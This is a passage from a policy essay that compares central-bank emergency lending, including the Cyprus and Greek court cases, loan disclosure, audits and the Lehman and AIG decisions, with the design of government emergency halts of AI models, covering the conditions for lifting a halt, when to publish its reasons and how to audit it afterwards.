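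The *Chrysostomides* case dealt more directly with the ECB's announcement, which the ECB called a "mere declaration of intent" with no legal effect. The General Court of the European Union disagreed and found that the Governing Council had actually decided to oppose the existing level of ELA from 26 March. It then found that the decision had not required Cyprus to adopt the measures that hurt the depositors, because Cyprus could have made its banks solvent in some other way. That was possible in theory, but Cyprus had only four days to do it, its banks were closed, and its government could not borrow at affordable rates.

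The General Court dismissed the compensation claims in July 2018 because the depositors had not shown that any EU institution had acted unlawfully (General Court of the European Union's *The Court rejects the claims for compensation* (2018)). But it accepted that the Eurogroup, the group of finance ministers, could make the EU liable for damages. In December 2020 the Court of Justice overturned that finding and dismissed the depositors' appeals entirely, as Stockwatch reported. It also held that earlier, gentler rescues of other countries had not given Cypriot depositors a legitimate expectation of the same treatment (AEA-EAL (2020)).

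*Consequences of the Eurogroup decision on Cyprus cases* (Korogiannakis and Pafiti, 2021) reports that the General Court removed many similar cases from its register in June 2021. After bank investors lost another case in January 2023, Lexxion's *The European Commission in not Responsible for the Bail-in of Investors* reported that no investor in a failed or restructured bank had yet persuaded an EU court to hold the EU's institutions responsible for their losses.

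The main Greek case was about access to an outside legal opinion on how to interpret Article 14.4. The ECB had obtained the opinion in April 2015, two months before the Council held the ceiling. Varoufakis and Fabio De Masi, a German politician, asked to see it. More than 30,000 people supported a campaign for its release, according to De Masi's *De Masi/Varoufakis vs. European Central Bank*. The ECB refused in October 2017, and the two men sued that December.

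They lost in March 2019, when the General Court accepted that the ECB needed to protect its "space to think". On appeal, an Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, sided with the two men, according to DiEM25, Varoufakis's political movement. The Court of Justice still dismissed the appeal in December 2020 and ordered them to pay costs (FRA's *CJEU Case C-342/19 P / Judgment* (2020)). They had asked only to read the opinion, so the judges never had to decide whether holding the ceiling was lawful.

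The ECB published a document on its ELA procedures in October 2013, seven months after the Cyprus deadline, and replaced it with the full ELA agreement in June 2017 (ECB (2017)). Business Recorder's *ECB lifts lid on enigmatic emergency bank lifeline terms* (2017) noted that the terms now included the interest rate banks pay. The solvency test in the current version gives a government a clearer idea of what its banks must achieve. It would not have settled the argument over Cyprus, because the Governing Council would still have had to judge whether a rescue was a "credible prospect".

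### Conditions for lifting a halt

An overseer that has halted an AI system would have similar leverage over the developer, because the developer loses customers every day while the overseer loses little by waiting. Officials could use that pressure to obtain concessions unrelated to the danger, such as a cheaper government contract, the end of a lawsuit or the dismissal of an outspoken executive. The Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 order in return for commitments from Anthropic. Their specific terms remain undisclosed, so outsiders cannot check that all of them concerned the flaw.

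One remedy is to require every emergency halt to state the conditions for lifting it. Stating a condition was not enough in Cyprus, where the ECB named one in its announcement but Cyprus could meet it only by reaching a deal with negotiators who included the ECB. A halt that lasted until the developer "reached a satisfactory agreement" with the government would have the same problem. A better condition would be one the developer could meet through its own work, such as showing that an independent laboratory could no longer make the model carry out a particular attack.

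The overseer may not know enough in the first hours to write a condition like that. A law could give it a few days to do so, and let it change the condition later if it published a reason connected to the danger. The overseer would need to be able to make changes because a developer might block the attack named in the order but not a closely related one.

Officials could also avoid the rule by threatening a halt without ordering one. In June 2026 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models before any legal order existed. The General Court's treatment of the ECB's "declaration of intent" suggests that the law could treat a demand to comply or face a halt as an order. The overseer would then have to put the demand in writing, justify it and submit it to after-the-fact review.

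An overseer could also apply pressure by doing nothing, much as the ECB did when it left the ceiling on emergency lending to Greek banks unchanged. A developer might fix the flaw and apply to have the halt lifted, then wait weeks for a reply while officials made further demands. The law could set a deadline for the reply and require the overseer to name the unmet condition if it refused.

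## When should the public learn what was done?

A law that requires an overseer to give reasons for halting an AI system must also specify when the public may read them. Central banks usually delay naming the firms they lend to in an emergency, sometimes for years. Depositors who learn that a bank needs emergency money may withdraw their own, so naming the bank can start the run that the loan was meant to prevent. Some banks put off borrowing until it is too late because of stigma, the harm they expect if others learn that they needed emergency help.

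### The borrowers' lists of 1932

The best evidence that exposure harms borrowers comes from the release of borrowers' names without approval in 1932. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a US government agency, began lending secretly to struggling banks that February. In July, Congress required monthly lists of new borrowers. According to *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017), President Hoover planned to veto the law, but the Senate majority leader assured him that nobody would publish the names without Congress's approval. On 22 August, South Trimble, the clerk of the House of Representatives, released the first list on his own initiative, and the *New York Times* printed it.

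The list covered only loans from the last eleven days of July, because Trimble had no other names. Banks were listed based on the date of their loans rather than their health, so economists can compare listed and unlisted banks in something close to an experiment. In *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), Federal Reserve economist Sriya Anbil found that depositors withdrew more from the listed banks, and that this effect faded once later lists had named other banks. The abstract of the journal version, Anbil (2018), repeats the first finding but omits the second, so the fading is less certain.

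The lists also changed which banks borrowed from the RFC. Many banks could borrow instead through the Federal Reserve's discount window, its standing loan program for banks, which still kept borrowers' names secret. Anbil and Vossmeyer (2019), in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, found that only weaker banks kept using the RFC, while the discount window attracted stronger ones. Depositors who saw a bank's name on a later list therefore had better reason to think it was weak.

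Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017) estimated that loans at the named banks fell by 15.3 percentage points relative to banks that used only the discount window. Being named probably does not explain the whole gap, because banks that kept borrowing from the RFC, not all of which were named, also cut their loans by 5.5 points, and weak banks might have shrunk anyway.

### What banks pay to avoid the discount window

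In December 2007 the Federal Reserve began auctioning loans to the same banks that could use the discount window, against the same collateral. A bank that bid above the discount window's interest rate was offering to pay extra for much the same loan. *Discount window stigma during the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2015) puts this premium at about 0.44 percentage points, rising to 1.26 after Lehman Brothers failed. On a 28-day loan of $1 billion, that is roughly $340,000 and $980,000 respectively.

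The Federal Reserve did not publish the names of discount window borrowers at the time, but banks feared that others would work out who had borrowed, for example from the weekly lending totals the Fed published for each district.

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, banks have also known that the Federal Reserve will publish their names about two years after they borrow from its discount window. *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) examined individual overnight loans to banks from April 2014 to July 2024. It counted a loan as evidence of stigma if the bank paid more than the discount window would have charged. The table gives the results for US banks.

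| Period | Share of overnight borrowing above the discount window rate | Average premium (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 to 10 March 2020 | Close to zero | 0.14 |
| 16 and 17 September 2019, a shortage of cash in money markets | 6.6% | 0.36 |
| 11 to 31 March 2020, the start of the pandemic | 38.0% | 0.04 |
| July 2022 to 8 March 2023 | 14.6% | 0.10 |
| 9 March to May 2023, the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and others | 12.0% | 0.22 |
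| June 2023 to July 2024 | 19.0% | 0.13 |

Few of these banks were paying extra because they lacked collateral. In the spring of 2023, the collateral they had already placed at the discount window would have let them borrow, on average, 76 per cent of the money there. Public encouragement did not work quickly either. In March 2020 the eight largest US banks announced that they had used the discount window, hoping to make borrowing from it respectable, but on 20 March US banks still borrowed 83 per cent of their overnight funds at higher rates.

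The two-year rule applied throughout the decade, so the study cannot show how much of the premium it caused. But the premium rose and fell while the rule stayed the same, and banks had paid one in 2007 and 2008 without any such rule. Banks seem to worry more about what others might learn within days than about disclosure two years later.

Banks' fear of looking weak may also be mistaken. Only 0.4 per cent of discount window borrowers failed during the decade, compared with 0.7 per cent of all the banks studied and 2.4 per cent of those that paid a premium to borrow elsewhere.

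Armantier and colleagues estimate that the stigma of borrowing from the central bank cost small banks nearly $500 million in the year after the 2023 failures. This looks far too high. By their own figures, the stigma affected $1.3 billion of borrowing a day and added 0.13 percentage points a year to the interest rate, which comes to less than $2 million. The greater danger is that stigma leads a bank to wait too long before going to the central bank, and by then it cannot borrow anywhere.

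### Northern Rock and the secret loans of 2008

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, relied heavily on short-term money markets and ran out of funding in the summer of 2007. The Bank of England agreed to lend to it. According to Plenderleith's (2012) *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance*, officials thought they had to announce the loan because Northern Rock's public statements about its funding would otherwise mislead investors. The BBC reported the loan on the evening of 13 September, before the announcement. Customers queued outside branches the next morning, and the run ended only after the government guaranteed their deposits on 17 September.

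A year later the Bank of England kept two much larger loans secret. HBOS began borrowing on 1 October 2008 and Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) on 7 October. Their combined borrowing peaked at £61.5 billion on 17 October. The Bank mostly lent them government securities in exchange for mortgages and other loans, so the lending did not appear in its weekly balance sheet. The lending also looked like borrowing from an existing scheme open to all banks.

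The Treasury promised to cover as much as £18 billion of the Bank's losses (National Audit Office, 2009). Ministers must normally tell Parliament about such a promise or, if it has to stay confidential, tell the heads of two House of Commons committees. The Chancellor told neither. Some of the Bank's directors found out only when the public did, on 24 November 2009, ten months after HBOS made its last repayment. Financial markets barely reacted to the news.

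Plenderleith, a former executive director of the Bank, concluded that the secrecy was right and the delay reasonable. None of the people he interviewed disagreed about the secrecy, but most had taken part in the events. The Independent argued at the time of the disclosure that the Bank could have named both borrowers immediately if the government had promised not to let them fail. Such a promise would have been hard to make on 1 October, when the government had no rescue plan ready to announce, but was more realistic after 8 October, when ministers said they would put public money into the banks.

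Secrecy also affected people outside the two banks. Lloyds TSB shareholders voted on 19 November 2008 to take over HBOS, six days after HBOS's secret borrowing peaked at £25.4 billion. Some of them later sued. In 2019 the High Court in London found that Lloyds should have told its shareholders about the emergency loans, but dismissed the claim because the claimants had not shown that the omission caused them a loss.

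The House of Commons Treasury Committee accepted that the loans had to stay secret from the public, but not from its chairman. It thought the Chancellor had worried too much about putting the information in writing and could have orally briefed its chairman and the head of the Public Accounts Committee, who should also have been told, according to UK Parliament's *Treasury breached own guidelines on Bank guarantee, MPs say* (2010). The Public Accounts Committee called the failure to tell them a breach of long-established procedure, according to UK Parliament's *Report on maintaining stability across the banking system released* (2010).

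The timing of the disclosure was partly accidental. The Bank considered going public in September and October 2009 but decided against it. It later did so partly because the National Audit Office was about to publish its own report. The government has since agreed that, whenever the Treasury covers the Bank's losses on an emergency loan, the Chancellor will brief the heads of both committees orally at the time. The Chancellor and the Bank's governor must also consider every three months whether to tell the public. Plenderleith recommended a similar review for loans that the Treasury does not cover.

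### How the United States came to publish names

In May 2008, Bloomberg reporter Mark Pittman filed a Freedom of Information Act request for records of the Federal Reserve's lending, and Bloomberg sued that November. The Federal Reserve argued that the law protected confidential business information and that naming borrowers would harm them and discourage others from seeking help.

A federal appeals court ruled for Bloomberg in March 2010. It held that the exemption for business information covers what an agency obtains from someone else, but the Federal Reserve had created the details of its loans itself by deciding to make them. The court said that if the risk of stigma justified secrecy, Congress would have to write that into the law. The Federal Reserve did not appeal further, but a group of large banks did. The Supreme Court declined to hear their case on 21 March 2011, and ten days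 later the Federal Reserve released about 29,000 pages of documents, which named discount window borrowers.

By then Congress had also ordered the Federal Reserve, through the Dodd-Frank Act, to publish details of its emergency facilities and rescues by 1 December 2010. The Fed released records of more than 21,000 transactions that day. The records left out discount window loans, so Bloomberg's lawsuit still mattered. Neither release set off a run, but both came more than two years after the worst of the panic.

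Dodd-Frank also set disclosure delays for later lending. For a Section 13(3) facility, the Federal Reserve must publish names, amounts and terms one year after it ends the facility. For a discount window loan, it has until the end of the eighth quarter after the quarter of the loan. The chair may release these details sooner in both cases.

The two rules can have much the same effect. The Federal Reserve had until March 2025 to name a bank that borrowed from the Bank Term Funding Program in March 2023, because the programme stayed open for a year. The deadline was the same for a discount window loan made that month.

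Congress gets these details earlier. The Federal Reserve must report its justification for a Section 13(3) loan, the borrowers, the amounts and the collateral within seven days, and must update the report every 30 days. If the Fed chair asks in writing, the committees must keep the borrowers' identities confidential, and only their senior members from each party may see them. Restricting access this way reduces the risk of another leak like Trimble's.

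In 2020 the Federal Reserve chose to publish borrowers' names each month for the facilities that used CARES Act money. It withheld names for the commercial paper, primary dealer and money market fund facilities, where identifying borrowers was more likely to start a run.

### Publishing an emergency halt in stages

Most of the reasons for keeping a loan secret do not apply to a deployment halt. Users notice at once when a model goes offline, so they will ask why even if the overseer has published nothing. After Commerce's private letter of June 2026, the public had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of the order for several days. Customers may move to a rival during a halt, but they cannot drain the company's cash overnight as depositors can drain a bank's.

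Outsiders may not notice a training halt, so an overseer could keep one secret for longer. But investors might then put money into the company without knowing that work on its next product had stopped, much as Lloyds shareholders voted on the HBOS takeover without knowing about HBOS's emergency loans. Secrecy would also make it easier for officials to demand unrelated favours in return for lifting the halt. The overseer could publish the order but withhold trade secrets, such as how the developer was training the model.

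Fear of exposure could still do harm if an overseer relies on developers to report problems, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may keep quiet if a report is likely to lead to a public halt. The overseer could reduce this fear by stating in the halt order that the developer had come forward, and by keeping reports that do not lead to a halt confidential. A duty to report, with penalties for hiding a danger, would also help.

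A halt might damage a developer's reputation long after the halt ended. After the US government closed every bank for several days in March 1933, it let some reopen sooner than others. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that deposits grew more slowly at banks that reopened late, even by a few days, than at comparable or weaker banks that reopened quickly, and that the stigma lasted for a decade. An overseer that takes three weeks to lift a halt should therefore say publicly if it spent one of those weeks waiting for a laboratory, because customers might otherwise take the delay as a sign of how dangerous the model was.

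The strongest reason for secrecy in a halt is that a full description of the flaw, such as a jailbreak, could help attackers. Switching off one model does not remove the danger if the same technique works on a competitor's, so the overseer would need to warn other developers privately before publishing the details. This is a reason to withhold the technical evidence, but not the order or a general statement of the reasons for it. The overseer could publish each kind of record on its own timetable.

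| Record | When the public could see it | Who could see it earlier | Reason for any delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order | The same day | The developer | None for a deployment halt |
| The reasons | A short statement with the order, and a fuller one within about a week | The developer and senior legislators | Officials may still be checking the facts |
| The technical evidence | Once developers have fixed the flaw, or on a fixed date if that comes first | The developer, other affected developers and independent testers | Attackers could use it |
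| The deliberations | After several years | Auditors and courts | Officials may speak less frankly if they expect early publication |

For example, the short statement could say that a model had helped testers break into a protected computer system, without explaining how. Independent testers should see the evidence straight away, since a developer that disputes it cannot wait months for a neutral opinion.

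The Federal Reserve set a precedent for disclosing deliberations by publishing full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. Delayed publication works only if officials keep proper records in the meantime. The Bank of England did so for its 2008 loans, according to Plenderleith, but no record survives of the inspection that preceded its refusal to rescue Overend in 1866.

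The date for publishing technical evidence is the hardest to set. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. Some AI flaws may take longer to fix, and a developer that has released a model's weights publicly cannot fix the copies people have downloaded. The law could allow extensions for particular passages, with a new decision every three months, as in Britain. Someone other than the overseer should make that decision, because the same evidence might show that the halt was a mistake.

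## Who checks the books afterwards, and what have audits found?

A published list of loans shows who received money, but not whether officials followed their own rules or owned shares in the borrowers. Finding that out takes an auditor who can demand documents and question staff. The Federal Reserve's main outside auditor is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and had no power to examine emergency lending until 2009.

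### What GAO may examine

GAO could not audit the Federal Reserve at all between 1933 and 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress then let it look at the Federal Reserve's bank supervision and its role in the payment system through the *Federal Banking Agency Audit Act* (1978). The Act kept four areas closed:

- dealings with foreign central banks and governments
- decisions and actions on monetary policy, including discount window loans
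- transactions ordered by the committee that sets interest rates
- internal discussions of any of these

Two years later the two bodies agreed on which records were off limits (GAO, 1980). The Act did not mention Section 13(3), then almost forgotten, but the usual reading of the exclusions covered it too.

Congress opened emergency lending to audit in two steps. In May 2009 it allowed audits of Section 13(3) help for single firms, such as the Maiden Lane loans. A year later the Dodd-Frank Act extended audits to lending facilities, but only for four purposes listed in Title 31 of the U.S. Code. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) may assess a facility's accounting and internal controls, whether its collateral rules protect taxpayers, whether it improperly favours some eligible borrowers, and how it chooses and pays contractors. GAO may not judge whether the facility was good economic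 policy.

Within those limits, GAO can demand emails and financial records, and the Federal Reserve must write GAO's right of access into every agreement with a borrower. In return, GAO must generally keep borrowers' names out of its reports, including those to Congress, until the Federal Reserve publishes the names or the facility has been closed for a year.

### The audit of 2011

Dodd-Frank also ordered a one-time audit of the crisis lending from December 2007 to July 2010. GAO spent about a year on it and published *Federal Reserve System* (2011) in July of that year. Its staff read internal documents, interviewed officials, analysed loan data and checked the work of the Federal Reserve's private auditor, Deloitte. They could not cover ordinary discount window loans, because Congress had not given them access to those made before the Act.

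Emergency loans had peaked at more than $1 trillion in late 2008, but none of the closed programmes had lost money, and earlier audits had reported no significant accounting problems. GAO also checked whether borrowers had pledged enough collateral. At the facility for primary dealers, 50 of 1,376 loans had too little collateral. The total shortfall was about 0.1 per cent of the money lent, and GAO saw no sign that the errors favoured anyone.

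GAO was more critical of how the Federal Reserve had hired outside firms. The regional reserve banks, mainly the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, awarded 103 contracts worth $659.4 million, including eight of the ten largest without competition. One day after announcing the commercial paper facility, the New York bank chose PIMCO, an investment manager, to run it. The need for speed explains that choice, but not the length of some contracts. The New York bank awarded its longest and most expensive contracts without competition. These ran for more than two years, and some could have lasted ten. Federal agencies can generally sign noncompetitive emergency contracts for a year at most, but their purchasing rules do not bind the reserve banks.

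The New York Fed's conflict-of-interest rules were written for a lender to banks, so they did not specifically restrict staff from owning shares in an insurer. On 19 September 2008, three days after the AIG rescue, the New York Fed's president let a senior official keep shares in AIG and General Electric while advising on both companies. The ethics officer had recommended this because the official's work was critical and the shares were a small part of the official's wealth. By then the official also had confidential information about the companies, so selling the shares might have broken securities law. GAO did not judge whether the decision was right, but it pointed out that a crisis may leave no time for a proper review, which is a good reason to settle such rules beforehand.

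Contractors were harder to police. In December 2008 the New York bank asked thirteen of them to declare any conflicts of interest in writing, and only five replied. One said it knew of none, but a company in the same group began borrowing from one of the programmes that month. The bank's ethics officer discovered this two years later, when he read the list of borrowers that Dodd-Frank required the Federal Reserve to publish. GAO found no case in which a conflict had undermined the lending.

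On fair treatment, GAO found that eligible borrowers generally got the same terms. The exceptions were poorly recorded:

- Reserve banks barred or restricted at least 30 banks in the loan auctions that began in December 2007. The Federal Reserve could not confirm that its list was complete.
- In late 2008 the Federal Reserve lent to affiliates of four primary dealers: Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup. It had no document explaining why it chose those four.
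- In January 2009 it tightened the rules of the commercial paper facility, which would probably have excluded an entity sponsored by AIG had it been a new applicant. The entity went on borrowing until a week before the facility closed. Officials could not readily produce any record of the decision to allow this.

GAO ruled out widespread favouritism in the data it tested, but these gaps make that finding less reassuring because GAO could not test decisions whose reasons nobody had written down.

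### Why the total of $16 trillion misleads

The audit's most quoted number, $16.1 trillion, was also its least useful. In one table, GAO added up every loan in the broad programmes and counted each overnight renewal as a new loan, as critics did in their totals of "tens of trillions".

GAO corrected for this in its next table by multiplying each loan by the number of days it was meant to last and dividing by 365. A $10 billion loan for a full year counts as $10 billion, and an overnight loan of the same size counts as about $27 million. The total falls to $1.1 trillion. Overnight loans to primary dealers and their affiliates shrink from more than half of the total to about 3 per cent, and Morgan Stanley drops from the second-largest direct borrower to the sixteenth.

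Neither total shows how much money was at risk at one time. The best figure for that is the peak in outstanding loans, which was no more than $1.6 trillion by the broadest measure, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). CRS thought GAO's presentation had arguably sensationalised the lending. GAO explained the problem beside the table, but the press widely cited the larger number. An auditor of emergency AI halts could cause similar confusion by adding up each day's "users affected", which would count one customer cut off for 18 days as 18 customers.

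### What the Federal Reserve changed

GAO made seven recommendations and has marked six as implemented.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Seek competition for urgent contracts and limit their length | New purchasing guidelines in June 2013 |
| Review the rules on employees' conflicts of interest | Revised rules on share ownership in July 2011 |
| Adopt a full policy on contractors' conflicts | Revised purchasing policy at the New York bank in August 2013 |
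| Guide staff on when to restrict riskier borrowers | GAO accepted the fixed terms of the 2020 facilities as an answer |
| Track possible losses across all emergency lending | GAO accepted the loss estimates made for the 2020 facilities |
| Set out how to document each use of Section 13(3) | The 2015 rule on reports to Congress |
| State which decisions need approval from Washington | Open |

Some of these verdicts are generous. GAO's explanation for closing the recommendation on contractors' conflicts describes limits on the length of urgent contracts and does not mention conflicts. GAO closed the recommendation on riskier borrowers because staff had no discretion to vary the published terms of the 2020 facilities, but the problem could return if a future facility gives staff that discretion.

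GAO's open recommendation is that the Federal Reserve write down which unusual decisions a reserve bank must refer upwards, which would have covered the AIG-sponsored borrower. GAO last asked about the recommendation in June 2021 and received no new information. GAO can recommend changes and publicise a refusal, but it cannot force the Federal Reserve to act.

### Reviews of the 2020 lending

The CARES Act required further GAO audits, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve System Audits*, and GAO has reported regularly on the facilities that used the Act's money. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also examined how officials monitored the credit quality of Main Street loans.

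GAO's follow-up found that officials were better prepared than in 2008. Before opening the facilities, they had estimated losses under several scenarios, including severe ones, and used the results to decide how much Treasury money each facility needed. They later used similar estimates when adjusting terms, such as when they cut the minimum size of some Main Street loans from $250,000 to $100,000.

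Congress also created a Congressional Oversight Commission to monitor the lending as it happened and report monthly. Each of the four party leaders in Congress filled one of its five seats. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader had to choose the fifth member, the chair, together, but they never did. One of the four members, Bharat Ramamurti, then left to work in the Biden White House. The commission still published reports and held hearings, but the lack of a chair weakened it. GAO, by contrast, already had a head, a staff and legal powers when the pandemic began. A law on emergency halts could avoid this problem by assigning the review to an existing auditor, or by naming someone to fill a vacant post if the politicians responsible for the appointment cannot agree within a month.

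### The campaign to "Audit the Fed"

Some critics thought none of these audits went far enough. Ron Paul, a Republican congressman from Texas who wanted to abolish the Federal Reserve, led a campaign to lift the 1978 exclusions. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, took up the cause in the Senate. In May 2010 the Senate voted 96–0 for Sanders's amendment to Dodd-Frank, which became the basis for the one-time audit. He won that support by leaving out interest-rate decisions. The same day, the Senate rejected a broader version from David Vitter, 62–37.

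The House passed Paul's bill in July 2012 by 327 votes to 98, and a similar one in September 2014 by 333 to 92, but neither became law. His son, Senator Rand Paul, forced a Senate vote in January 2016 that went 53–44 in favor, short of the 60 votes needed to move the bill forward. House committees reported new versions in 2016 and 2017, and Representative Thomas Massie introduced the bill again in 2025.

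Auditors already check the Federal Reserve's books, despite what the slogan "Audit the Fed" suggests. The bills behind the slogan would have let the Government Accountability Office (GAO) evaluate monetary policy and lending on their merits, which *House Report 114-692*, from the U.S. House of Representatives, calls a "full audit". Supporters argue that an institution with so much public power should not be able to put its most important decisions beyond the reach of Congress's own investigators. In *Central Bank Undersight*, Levin and Skinner (2024) argue for stronger oversight on the grounds that the Constitution gave Congress power over the value of money, so Congress has a duty to supervise the body it delegated that power to.

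The Federal Reserve replies that such audits would become a tool of political pressure. Janet Yellen, as chair, said they would mean "real-time second guessing of policy decisions". A member of Congress who disliked a rate rise could immediately order an investigation of it, and officials might hold back from the next rise to avoid another investigation. The St. Louis Fed's *Is the Fed Audited?* adds that, unlike a set of accounts, a policy decision has no clear standards to be audited against.

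The objection about pressure is strong for interest rates, which officials set every few weeks and politicians nearly always want lower. It is weaker for emergency lending, because an evaluation that begins after a facility has closed cannot influence that facility's loans, though it may make officials more cautious next time. Congress could have let GAO judge the merits of closed facilities while still barring it from reviewing interest-rate decisions. The point about standards is harder to answer, because an auditor needs a clear question to investigate.

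### Three questions an audit can ask

Auditors of an emergency power can examine whether officials followed the rules, whether the power worked, and whether the decision was right given what officials knew at the time. GAO's 2011 report was almost entirely about the rules. GAO could give a clear answer by comparing a loan with the published terms, or a contract with the purchasing policy.

Whether the lending worked depends on what would have happened without it. Use of the facilities fell as markets recovered in 2009, but that alone does not show the facilities caused the recovery. Economists can compare firms that could borrow with similar firms that could not, but this takes time and usually leaves some doubt.

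To judge the decision itself, an auditor has to ignore how it turned out. This is very difficult because people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. For example, in January 2009 the New York bank estimated that the commercial paper facility might lose about $35 billion in a severe downturn, nearly three times the bank's own capital. The facility lost nothing. The decision to lend would have looked reckless if the economy had got worse, but an auditor who starts from the actual result may call the lending safe and overlook the serious risk, clear from the January estimate, that officials chose to take.

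Auditors using hindsight would judge emergency halts more harshly. Suppose, with invented figures, that an overseer receives 100 warnings over many years, each with a 20 per cent chance of being real. Each halt costs $100 million, and each real attack would cost $1 billion. Halting every time costs $10 billion and prevents $20 billion of damage, so it is the right policy. But 80 of the 100 halts would stop a harmless model. An auditor who judged each halt by its outcome would condemn those 80, and the overseer would learn to wait for proof.

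The other 20 might not look much better. A bad loan shows up as a loss in the accounts, but a successful halt prevents the attack that would have justified it, so the developer can always say that no attack would have happened.

### What an auditor of a halt would need

GAO could reconstruct much of the 2008 lending because every loan left a record of its date, amount and collateral. Even so, poor documentation of some prices kept it from concluding whether the primary dealers' collateral had been valued consistently. With an AI system, far more of the evidence can disappear. A developer may alter or delete the model while fixing it, and officials may decide on the basis of phone calls. An emergency halt should therefore immediately oblige both sides to preserve:

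- the exact version of the model's weights, with its safeguards and settings
- logs of the incident and of the tests that led to the halt
- for a training halt, the last saved copy of the unfinished model and the records of its training
- the overseer's decision file, which holds the evidence, advice and objections officials had when they signed, with the time each item arrived

Preserved weights let an auditor repeat the test that caused the alarm. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 before the model returned. Testing the improved version could not show whether the original flaw was as serious as officials believed, so an auditor would need the old version. The auditor would also have to run the same test on rival models to see how much the flaw added to what attackers could already do.

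Weights are valuable and possibly dangerous, so copying them to a government office would create a new risk of theft. The developer could instead keep them in sealed storage while the auditor held a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the files. If anyone changed the files, the hash would no longer match. Logs may contain customers' private conversations, so the auditor should see only the parts relevant to the halt.

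The decision file matters most for the third question. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence in June, and Commerce has not published the evaluation it says it relied on. Officials who write down their reasons weeks later will know how the affair ended and may remember being more certain than they were. They should lock the file when they issue the order and put anything they learn afterwards in a separate one. One group of auditors could then judge the decision from the locked file alone, while another tested the model. The first group should also ask what officials could have found out in the time they had. An overseer with six hours to decide might reasonably skip a full evaluation, but should still call the developer's engineers.

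Auditing a halt requires people who can attack and test AI models, as well as accountants and lawyers. Hiring them after the halt would be too late. The New York Fed brought in the accounting firm KPMG in 2009 to check its contractors for conflicts of interest, and some of the reviews came 12 to 14 months into a contract, when the lending was already winding down. An auditor of halts could keep testers on contract in advance, but most people with the right skills have worked for a leading developer or hope to. They would have to declare those ties before the first emergency. A laboratory that advised the overseer to order a halt should not also check whether that advice was sound.

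## How are some firms favoured over others in an emergency?

An auditor can look for favouritism in a lending facility by comparing each loan with the published terms. If officials decide one firm at a time, there are no common terms to compare against, and people may argue for years about why one firm got help and another did not. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns. On 15 September it let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and the next day it lent to AIG.

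### Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and AIG

Congress later made the Federal Reserve explain its emergency loans. The Fed explained the Bear Stearns and AIG loans in separate reports, both titled *Report Pursuant to Section 129 of the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act*. Lehman's parent company got no loan, so no such report explains the refusal. Much of the evidence about Lehman comes from two investigations with the power to demand documents, one by a commission Congress created and one by an examiner for the bankruptcy court. The economist Laurence Ball used both to reconstruct the decision in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016).

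| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers | AIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $12.9 billion over a weekend, then about $29 billion to buy unwanted assets | Nothing for the parent company | Up to $85 billion |
| Collateral | $13.8 billion of assets for the first loan; a $30 billion pool of mostly mortgage assets for the second | Disputed | A large part of AIG's assets, including shares in its insurance companies |
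| Stated reason | A sudden default could disrupt short-term lending between financial firms | Too little collateral for a lawful loan | A default could cause runs on money market funds and losses at banks |
| Who decided | Four governors on 14 March and five on 16 March, the second time with the Treasury Secretary's support | Mainly the Treasury Secretary, according to Ball | Five governors, with the Treasury Secretary's support |

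Bear Stearns repaid the first loan on the Monday, with nearly $4 million in interest. The second was riskier because it could run for ten years and Bear Stearns's own valuations set the price of the assets securing it. JPMorgan agreed to bear the first $1.1 billion of losses, according to the Federal Reserve. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson wrote that any loss to the central bank would reduce the profits it pays to the Treasury, so taxpayers were exposed to any further losses.

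The Federal Reserve declined to estimate the value of AIG's collateral, saying that any figure would be "speculative" and might lower the price AIG could get for the businesses it was selling. Officials have said they refused to lend to Lehman because it had too little collateral, yet two days later they accepted AIG's collateral while declining to estimate its value.

The AIG loan also helped the firms that AIG owed money to, whereas Lehman's creditors had to seek repayment through bankruptcy court. A panel that Congress set up to monitor the bailouts found that the government could have pressed private firms to share the cost, but instead AIG's creditors and business partners were all paid in full (Luhby, 2010, *AIG bailout spared Wall Street, watchdog says*). The panel complained that officials had made taxpayers bear "the full cost and the full risk" (Los Angeles Times, 2010).

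### The argument about Lehman

Ben Bernanke, Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who then ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, have all said they wanted to save Lehman but the law did not let them. Federal Reserve officials read the requirement that loans be secured "to the satisfaction" of the reserve bank as ruling out any significant risk of loss. Bernanke told the commission in 2010 that saving Lehman would have meant "breaking the law".

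Ball thinks Lehman had enough collateral. He estimates that its assets and its debts, realistically valued, were each about $570 billion. About $115 billion of the debt was unsecured and not due for at least a year. Even if every other creditor had demanded repayment at once, Lehman would have needed $455 billion, less than the $570 billion of assets it had to pledge. He estimates that it actually needed about $88 billion to keep going for weeks or months, and had at least $131 billion in assets of the kinds the primary dealer facility accepted.

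Ball also finds no sign in the records that officials checked the collateral or discussed a legal barrier before the bankruptcy. On 23 September Bernanke told Congress that investors had had time to prepare for Lehman's failure. He first blamed the collateral in a speech on 7 October, and later said he regretted not being "more straightforward" in September. When the commission asked him for the shortfall in dollars, he did not give a figure. The New York bank's top lawyer testified that officials had never seriously considered a loan to the parent company.

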